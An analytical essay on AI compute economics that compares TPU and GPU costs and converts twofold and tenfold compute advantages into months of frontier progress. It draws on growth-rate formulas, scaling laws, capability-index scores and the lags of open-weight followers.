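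A data centre can cost less per gigawatt than another but more per unit of computing. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1.1 GW of power, about 700,000 H100e and a capital cost of $35 billion. That is $32 billion per gigawatt, compared with $45 billion for an Nvidia site. But it is also $50,000 per H100e, compared with about $45,000 for an Nvidia site with 400,000 GB200s. Ironwood, by contrast, provides more computing per gigawatt than the GB200 for about the same yearly cost, so its computing is cheaper.

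### The error budget

The table compares the choice of chip with the other unknowns in estimating a model's cost. The ranges for training FLOP are Epoch AI's 90% intervals, and the ranges for experiments and staff come from Cottier and colleagues.

| Unknown | Size of the possible error or omission |
|---|---|
| Training FLOP, when the developer publishes the details | Up to 3 times either way |
| Training FLOP, when outsiders guess the chips and the training time | Up to 31 times either way |
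| Utilisation | 18% to 56% in published runs, a threefold range |
| Number format | 2 times, if the estimate uses the wrong peak |
| Cloud price instead of ownership cost | 2 times on average |
| Experiments and failed runs | Total computing is 1.2 to 4 times the final run |
| Research staff | Total cost is 1.4 to 2.0 times the computing cost |
| TPU or GPU | 1.4 to 2.8 times |

For most undisclosed models, training FLOP is the largest source of uncertainty in the cost estimate. Suppose the FLOP estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, and utilisation and the hourly price by a factor of 1.5 each. Independent errors are rarely all in the same direction, so the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3.5 (found by adding the squares of the errors' logarithms). A possible twofold error from not knowing the chip type raises this only to 4.1.

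Some of these errors matter only for certain questions. If a developer publishes its chip-hours, the cost is chip-hours times hourly cost, so training FLOP and utilisation aren't needed and the price of the chip becomes the main unknown. Staff costs make the full cost of developing a model less sensitive to chip prices. Cottier and colleagues attribute 49% of Gemini Ultra's development cost to staff, partly because TPUs were cheap for Google. Computing was about half of the total, so doubling its price would raise the total by only about half.

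When an outsider compares two companies' computing costs and assumes the same utilisation and useful life for both, much of any error in those assumptions cancels in the ratio. Ignoring the difference in chip prices would still distort the ratio, because that difference lowers only Google's costs.

Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's accounts that Google was spending $15 billion to $20 billion a year on AI research and development at the end of 2025. If half of the midpoint, $8.75 billion, went to computing, it would pay for 690,000 H100e at the August 2025 rents for Blackwell GPUs, about $1.44 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI thinks Google pays less than $1, which would mean at least 1 million. SemiAnalysis' cost of $1.28 an hour for an Ironwood TPU works out at $0.55 per H100e-hour, enough for 1.8 million, though most of Google's TPUs were older. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research and development,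 so Google DeepMind could have had less than OpenAI or twice as much, depending on the cost of its computing.

Epoch AI avoids this problem in its main estimate for Google DeepMind by counting the chips Google owns and guessing the lab's share. The estimate is 1.58 million H100e for research and inference together, with a range of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The lab's share could be from 32% to 67%, a twofold range. TPU prices still affect the count, because Epoch AI divides Google's spending with Broadcom by an estimated price per chip. If an Ironwood cost $8,000 instead of $12,000, the same spending would have bought 50% more of them.

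Rankings by capital spending have the same weakness. At Epoch AI's chip prices, a dollar spent on Ironwoods buys Google 2.8 times as many H100e as a dollar spent on GB200s. Including the cost of servers, networks and buildings reduces the ratio to about 1.7, if an Ironwood costs $25,000 in a finished rack. Google's overall advantage is smaller still, because Nvidia GPUs make up about a quarter of the computing capacity it owns. A ranking by spending would therefore understate Google's capacity relative to that of a company that buys only from Nvidia, probably by a factor of between 1 and 2.

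## How many months a factor of two is worth

A company that gets twice as much computing for its money can train larger models than a rival with the same budget, but the rival may be able to start sooner. In the October 2025 discussion under Nesov's *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, one participant claimed that a twofold or larger advantage in computing is "plausibly less important than a delay of a year". The reply was that this reasoning has a limit, and that buyers would probably not accept a tenfold disadvantage.

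Nobody in the discussion converted the factors into time. Frontier developers have been increasing their training compute about fivefold a year. At that pace, a factor of two is worth about five months and a factor of ten about seventeen, so the claim and the reply are both right. Either can be wrong at other growth rates, which suit other questions.

### Converting a factor into time

If a quantity grows g-fold a year, then

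**time to grow k-fold = ln k ÷ ln g years**

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a twofold difference in frontier training compute, this gives 0.693 ÷ 1.609, or 0.43 years. A developer with half the leader's compute can therefore train a model today with as much compute as the leader used 5.2 months ago.

The table applies the formula to several rates. The rates for chips and training compute come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The range for algorithmic progress (the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability) spans two prominent estimates.

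| Quantity | Growth per year | Twofold is worth | Tenfold is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 21 months | 69 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 30 months |
| Algorithmic progress | 3–6 | 7.6–4.6 months | 25–15 months |
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| Training compute and algorithmic progress combined | 15–30 | 3.1–2.4 months | 10–8 months |

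The rate of improvement in performance per dollar is relevant to a buyer with a fixed budget. At that rate, if a TPU offers twice the performance per dollar of the average AI chip today, the average chip will match it in 21 months. For a developer with a fixed cluster, the relevant rate is that of algorithmic progress alone, which shows how long it will be before the cluster can train a model that would need a cluster twice as large today.

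The combined rate measures growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. At this rate, a developer with half the leader's compute and equally good algorithms can match the models the leader was training about three months ago. This is the best rate for estimating how far behind a company's models are, though equal gains in effective compute do not always bring equal gains in capability.

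The fivefold annual growth in training compute already includes better chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, and multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold growth, about the same as the growth in compute. Multiplying the fivefold growth by 1.49 again would count hardware progress twice, giving 7.5-fold growth and valuing a factor of two at 4.1 months instead of 5.2 months.

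The 1.49 is also an average over very uneven years. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66 and reports that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Just by waiting from 2024 to 2025, a buyer got 91% more performance per dollar, nearly a factor of two, compared with 23% for waiting from 2023 to 2024.

The fivefold annual growth in training compute may not last either. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so training runs can keep growing fivefold only if they use a rising share of the world's chips or run for longer. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, a factor of two would be worth nine months.

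### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Algorithmic progress is the least certain of these rates. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell by about a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

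A much higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. In an average weighted by the author's judgement of each level, it fell about 60-fold a year. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

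These studies partly measure different things. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, while MIRI's includes later stages of training. MIRI's also measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that others have already reached. A follower can copy known methods and train on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model (distillation). An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the leader is improving.

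Thin data is another cause, according to the essay. An estimate needs each model's training compute, capability and release date, and developers often don't disclose the compute. A line fitted to a handful of models can then give absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. More elaborate statistical methods rely on assumptions instead. One assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. The essay's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

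Some of the measured progress may come from using more compute. In experiments described in the essay, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer that switched to the transformer once and then only trained larger models would therefore appear to make algorithmic progress every year. Extrapolating such experiments to runs of 10²³ FLOP gives progress of 2.23-fold a year, but the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP.

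Some algorithms improve efficiency more at larger scale, which makes a lead in compute worth somewhat more than the formula implies. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵. If the gain grows steadily between those points, doubling a developer's compute multiplies its effective compute by about 2.2.

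*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, takes the most sceptical view. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Better data and other changes add to this, but the post argues that developers also count some hardware gains as algorithmic ones. Suppose a developer buys more chips, the extra communication cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The developer may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a constant utilisation has already counted it as compute.

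A new number format can cause the same error. If a chip supports a narrower format and engineers get training to work in it, the gain might appear once in the chip's peak performance and again as algorithmic progress.

The same post gives a worked example that keeps the factors separate. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Seven years later nanochat, a small open training program, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using eight H100s for three hours. The post suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down into

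**6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning for the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600**

The rate of improvement depends heavily on how it is defined. Under this split, which is a guess, learning algorithms alone improved 1.26-fold a year, and including better data raises that to 1.7-fold.

The next table shows how much the disagreement changes the value of a factor of two.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Twofold is worth, algorithms alone | Combined with fivefold compute growth |
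|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms | 1.3 | 32 months | 4.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 7.6 months | 3.1 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |
| *Gradient Updates* essay | 10 | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| MIRI, catch-up | 16–60 | 3.0–2.0 months | 1.9–1.5 months |

The yearly rates differ by a factor of nearly 50, but the values in the last column differ by only a factor of three because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. By every estimate, having half the leader's compute means a lag of less than five months.

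In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published how well each generation of the company's models predicts text after pretraining. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

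Outsiders had generally assumed more compute. If they overestimated the compute used for recent models, they also overestimated the growth of training compute and underestimated algorithmic progress by the same factor. The combined rate would stay about the same, and so would the three-month estimate.

Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 tripled effective compute, so a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would now need 10²⁶.

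Given Kaplan's figure, a twofold advantage in price-performance also matters more for how much research a company can do than for the size of its next model. At SemiAnalysis' 2025 price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $36 million on rented Ironwoods, and Anthropic could easily afford twice that. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

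All these rates can change quickly. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automated research. METR also found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. If effective compute now doubles in half the time it used to, a factor of two is worth only five to seven weeks.

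### Buying now or waiting a year

Suppose a developer can spend the same money on a cluster of size C that starts now or one of size 2C that starts in a year, perhaps because the better chips are sold out. After t years, the first cluster has done C × t of work and the second 2C × (t − 1). The totals are equal after two years, and from then on the second cluster is ahead. If the second cluster were ten times the size of the first, it would catch up less than six weeks after it started.

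Total FLOP is a poor measure in a race, because work done early is worth more than the same work done later. If a unit of compute loses value g-fold a year, a cluster that starts after d years and runs for L years is worth

**value = size × g⁻ᵈ × (1 − g⁻ᴸ) ÷ ln g**

When both clusters last equally long, everything cancels except the size and the delay. Waiting for a cluster k times as large then wins only if

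**k > gᵈ**

Solving for d gives the conversion formula again, so the months in the first table are also the longest wait each factor justifies. For a one-year wait, the value of waiting relative to starting now is k divided by g.

| Yearly loss of value | Value of waiting for 2C | Value of waiting for 10C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold | 1.34 | 6.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | 0.67 | 3.3 |
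| 5-fold | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 6-fold | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 15-fold | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 30-fold | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Waiting is better when the value is above 1. So the original claim holds if the value of compute falls by more than a factor of two a year, and the reply holds if it falls by less than a factor of ten.

A company that buys chips to rent them out would use the lowest rate, 1.49 a year, because the price of computing tends to fall as chips improve. For such a company, a twofold gain justifies a year's wait. The larger cluster would overtake the smaller one in total FLOP after two years, but in total value only after 2.7 years. Even this rate can be too high during a shortage, as in early 2026, when GPU rents rose by about 30%.

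A developer competing at the frontier loses more by waiting, because its rivals' training runs grow fivefold in a year. For that developer, a cluster with twice the compute that arrives a year late is worth only 0.4 times as much as the smaller cluster now, and it never catches up. With ten times the compute, the late cluster is worth twice as much as the smaller one and catches up about four months after it starts.

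The combined rates of 15 and 30 probably overstate how much a developer loses by waiting. A developer that starts a year later can also use that year's new algorithms, so most of the effect of algorithmic progress cancels out and the value of its compute falls about fivefold. The full loss applies when a developer holds back a finished model for a year, and would also apply to a developer that missed all of the year's algorithmic progress.

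A developer with no cluster might miss some algorithmic progress, because the experiments that find better algorithms need compute. How much it misses depends on how quickly rivals' methods become public. The right rate for a frontier developer is therefore between 5 and the combined rate. A factor of two is worth less than a year anywhere in that range. It is less certain that a factor of ten is worth more than a year, because the rate would exceed 10 if the developer missed enough algorithmic progress.

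Assuming equal lifetimes makes little difference. If a new generation of chips made both clusters worthless five years from now, the later cluster would have only four years of use. At the 1.49-fold rate, it would have to be 1.6 times as large to justify the wait, instead of 1.5 times. At the fivefold rate, it would still have to be 5 times as large, because nearly all the value comes in the first two years.

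The length of the wait matters far more. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If a developer could use one kind of chip immediately but had to build a site for the other, the cluster at the new site would have to be 2.3 times as large at the slowest rate and 29 times as large at the fivefold rate.

At the fivefold rate, a customer whose dollar buys 1.5 times as much training on Ironwood as on GB300 should wait no more than three months for Ironwood. Google's internal advantage, estimated at about 2.0 times, justifies a wait of up to five months. Of the figures quoted for TPUs, only the sixfold one would justify waiting a year, and no outside customer can buy TPUs at the price that figure is based on. In practice, a large developer can avoid the choice by using GPUs now and ordering TPUs for later, as Anthropic has done.

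### Comparison with the longest sensible training run

Epoch AI has used similar growth rates to estimate how long a training run should last. Here progress is a reason to start later, because the developer's release date is fixed and a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. A longer run has to start earlier, with worse ones. The amount of effective compute in a run of L years is then proportional to

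**L ÷ gᴸ**

which is largest when L is 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI's central estimates are threefold algorithmic progress and 1.35-fold growth in hardware price-performance, which together give 4.05-fold growth a year:

**1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months**

This matches Epoch AI's published median, which has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The 1.35 figure comes from a database of chip specifications, while the 1.49 figure is weighted by what buyers spent. Using 1.49 shortens the longest sensible run to 8.0 months, and also including sixfold algorithmic progress shortens it to 5.5 months.

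Epoch AI leaves out the growth of training budgets, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. Developers may also be able to adopt some new algorithms during a run. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing models instead of always starting from scratch, which would weaken the case for a strict limit.

The analysis also shows why a developer with half as many chips can't make up the difference by training for twice as long. With a fixed release date and Epoch AI's central rates, extending a run from 4.3 months to 8.6 raises its effective compute by only 21%, because the run has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. Doubling the number of chips would raise it by 100%. Extending a run from 8.6 months to 17.2 reduces its effective compute by 26%.

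Frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a factor of two in compute will be worth 6.5 months instead of 5.2.

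## What more compute and lost time do to capability

Converting a compute advantage into months of progress assumes that more compute can make up for older algorithms at a fixed rate. Benchmark scores broadly support this assumption when the advantage is a factor of two. Doubling the training compute of an otherwise identical model has added about two points on a broad capability index, while the best score on that index has risen by about 15 points a year. A doubling is so worth roughly two months of progress, or nearly five by the highest estimate. A lasting shortage of compute can set a developer back further, because a developer with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments.

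### What a doubling does to loss

Scaling laws predict pretraining loss from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain in even a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. With 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives the lowest loss at about 330 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. With twice the compute, the best choice is about 450 billion parameters and 74 trillion tokens:

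**10²⁶ FLOP: 1.69 + 0.049 + 0.060 = 1.799**

**2 × 10²⁶ FLOP: 1.69 + 0.044 + 0.054 = 1.788**

The loss falls by only 0.6%, but the part that training can remove falls by 10%. Each further doubling removes another 10% of what is left of that part. These figures are extrapolations, because the DeepMind team fitted the formula to much smaller models.

A small fall in loss can matter a lot. On OpenAI's internal test data, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company's models began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in capability as the loss approaches its floor, but it does not know where the floor is. The formula therefore can't show how much more a model with twice the compute could do.

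Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect most of the progress that developers made between 2023 and 2025. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on the company's own capability index. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which raised its score more than a larger pretraining run raised GPT-4.5's.

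### What a doubling does to benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures how capable a finished model is. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. When the two are equal, the method predicts that the model will score 50% on the benchmark. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.

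Scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* allow a rough estimate of how much capability extra compute adds when the date and methods stay the same. Meta trained the Llama models of each generation on the same text, so within a generation, training compute is proportional to model size.

| Models compared | Increase in compute | Points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
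| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10 times | 19.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 8.8 times | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 5.8 times | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | 51 times | 12.3 | 2.2 |

The gain per doubling shrinks as the models get larger. Part of the early gain comes from using compute more efficiently, because Meta trained the smallest models on far more text than was efficient for their size. The scores are also uncertain. The interval for Llama 3.1 405B runs from 115 to 131, so 2.2 points per doubling is a rough average.

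The best ECI score rose by 15.5 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, with a 90% range of 13 to 18. A gain of 2.2 points takes 1.7 months at that pace and 3.1 months at the pace before April 2024, which was 8.3 points a year. Making up a full year at the faster pace would take about seven doublings of compute, or 140 times as much.

The faster pace may not hold for all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of four measures, which was based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

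If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it added about 5 of the 15.5 points that ECI rose each year, or a third. The regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives compute a much larger share of frontier performance, 77% in its first period and 88% in its last. The top models' training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared by all developers had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase. If 88% of the yearly rise in ECI came from compute, doubling compute would add 5.9 points, equal to 4.6 months of progress.

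The estimates differ partly because frontier models gained compute and better methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Some improvements also work best in large runs, so they may count as compute gains in one analysis and algorithmic gains in another. The 88% looks too high for the most recent period, since Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* essay notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

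With GPT-5, OpenAI's better methods more than made up for a compute disadvantage far larger than twofold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, took 7.6 times as much training compute, but it scored 147.4 to GPT-5's 150.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may instead be a jump that came mainly from compute. The title of one analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gives the size of the jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If its training compute also rose fivefold, growth rates imply a gain of six to seven months, enough to explain the six months that Anthropic gained. Price is weak evidence of compute, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, also fits this explanation. It was only about one point above Anthropic's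 trend from before Mythos, as expected if one large training run had brought progress forward without raising the long-term rate.

### How far developers with less compute trail

Another test is how long developers with less compute take to match the leaders. The next table shows how long after the first model with an equal or higher ECI score each model was released.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | ECI | Earlier model | Lag in months |
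|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | not listed | 145.3 | o3 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 | o1 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | not listed | 144.6 | o3 | 7.5 |

All five models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b, and Chinese companies made the others. The lags are approximate because the best score rises in jumps. Across Kimi's confidence interval, the lag ranges from five to seven months. A developer's lag is also shortest when it releases a model and grows until it releases the next one. In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese score was still slightly below that of o3, which was then eight months old.

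The leading American developers are closer together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, so the tenth was about four months behind the first.

Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 gives a rough check on the arithmetic. GPT-5 probably used about 16 times as much compute, or four doublings. At 2.2 points per doubling, Kimi should have scored 8.6 points lower if its methods were equally good. But Kimi came out three months later, and progress from sources other than compute should have added about 2.6 points in that time, narrowing the expected gap to 6.0. The actual gap was 5.0. The close agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's compute ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

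These lags are a poor measure of what a leader would lose with less compute, because followers can rely on distillation and published methods. Followers may also tune their models to the benchmarks in the index, which would make the lags look shorter than they are on other tasks.

Leading labs also hold some models back from release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three internal models between July and October 2026 and was using them in its own research. Comparing only public releases therefore understates how far behind the followers are.

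Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, may soon show how losing compute affects a lab that trails the leaders. In November 2026, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, that delay implies Moonshot would lose about half its compute.

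If Moonshot released a new model every year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag would grow by only those three months if each model included everything the industry had learned by its release. But if each release improved on the last by no more than it does now, Moonshot would progress at half its present speed and fall another six months behind every year.

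### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the time horizon of AI agents if compute grew more slowly for everyone. The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of tasks agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. The horizon for tasks that agents complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

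In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to

**rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too, at λ ÷ β times that rate. The growth of the horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute, so halving one halves the other.

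Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to test one part of this, the prediction that the horizon rises with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A fit with one shared slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider two families decisive evidence.

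They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year and find that OpenAI's research compute grew at about the same rate as the horizon. These results imply that doubling training compute alone multiplies the horizon by about 1.4, which is as much as it grows in 3.4 months on trend.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than they would without the slowdown. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

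These delays depend on the assumption that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labour as an input. If growth in labour slows along with growth in compute, the result is the same. If labour keeps growing, progress slows less.

METR's investigation of Anthropic gives reason to doubt the assumption. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the doubling in the company's rate of progress since October 2025. It attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI doing research. The model could still be partly right, because AI systems doing research also need chips and Anthropic's experiments may have received far more compute. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's total compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second.

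### Why a lasting twofold shortfall can cost more

A buyer who pays twice as much for computing is at a disadvantage every year, while a late delivery may happen only once. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a developer that suddenly has half the leader's compute but equally good algorithms starts out two to three months behind. It also runs half as many experiments, so its algorithms gradually fall behind too. If it can't copy the leader's methods and frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the lag levels off at 5.2 months, the time frontier compute takes to double. If it can copy them quickly, the lag stays near two to three months.

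By contrast, a developer that gets no chips for a year and then receives a cluster as large as the leader's has no lasting shortage of compute. At worst, it has missed a year of algorithmic progress, which is worth five to six months at the combined rate of progress. In the model, half of such a gap closes within months once experiments resume. The model doesn't account for customers and staff the developer may lose during the delay.

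Delays may also recur. If every order arrives a year late, the developer always has the compute the leader had a year ago. Chips with twice the compute per dollar would reduce this lag from 12 months to about 7. A cheaper chip that always arrives a year late is therefore a bad choice for a frontier developer, even though a single late delivery may be tolerable.

The evidence on whether compute for experiments limits progress is mixed. The *Gradient Updates* essay argues that some of the most valuable innovations pay off only in large training runs, so a developer would struggle to find or use them without more compute. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR did not expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that forecast, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

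Serving customers makes a compute shortage worse for research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing went to running models for users. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 44 to serve customers, leaving 56 for research. With 200 units and the same customers, it would have 156 for research, 2.8 times as much. With only 50, it would have 6 left, and would have to turn customers away or almost stop its research.

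Such limits have already affected what developers train. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have meant training GPT-5 with 10²⁷ FLOP, using about half of those chips for three months. Josh You called this "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

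Revenue from customers also pays for the next cluster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects such growth to let Anthropic and OpenAI obtain a larger share of the world's chips. A company that has to turn customers away has less to spend on computing the following year. How much a factor of two adds this way is unknown, because revenue also depends on model quality.

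If compute growth slows, a twofold difference in compute will mean a longer lag. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, after which they can hardly grow faster than the industry. With threefold annual growth, having half the compute would cause a lasting lag of 7.6 months instead of 5.2.

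### Why a year's delay can cost more

The ECI scores are the most direct evidence that a year of progress adds more capability than a doubling of compute. A year added about seven times as many points as a doubling did in the Llama 3.1 models, and 2.6 times as many even assuming that compute produced 88% of the gains. A developer that releases a model a year late therefore has a much weaker product than one that releases on time with half the compute.

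An early start may also bring lasting benefits, but this is less certain. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, so a rival on the same path a year later would have had a tenth as much to spend. But Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in revenue and funding, even though OpenAI began the boom with ChatGPT and Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025.

Research know-how is hard to buy. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that have been able to spend billions of dollars on cutting-edge models, and judges that three of them, including Meta, are not succeeding. The paper attributes Meta's difficulties to dysfunction and changes of leadership. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, though it used many of them for advertising and content recommendations.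 Its case shows that compute is not enough without good research. It does not show that an earlier start produces good research, since Meta had already worked on AI for years.

Developers can also accumulate data over time, because they learn from each month of use where their models fail. But they can buy much of the data they need. The *Gradient Updates* essay suggests that better data may explain most of the progress usually credited to algorithms, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A company with enough money can therefore partly make up for a late start in data by buying it.

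A late developer also faces rivals with newer methods. The move to reasoning models raised scores by about as much as a typical year of progress, so a developer that missed it would have fallen far behind. Reasoning methods also spread quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, trained with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, passed its score just over four months later. A lead in methods may last longer when a developer keeps its best models and techniques to itself, as Anthropic did with its internal models in 2026.

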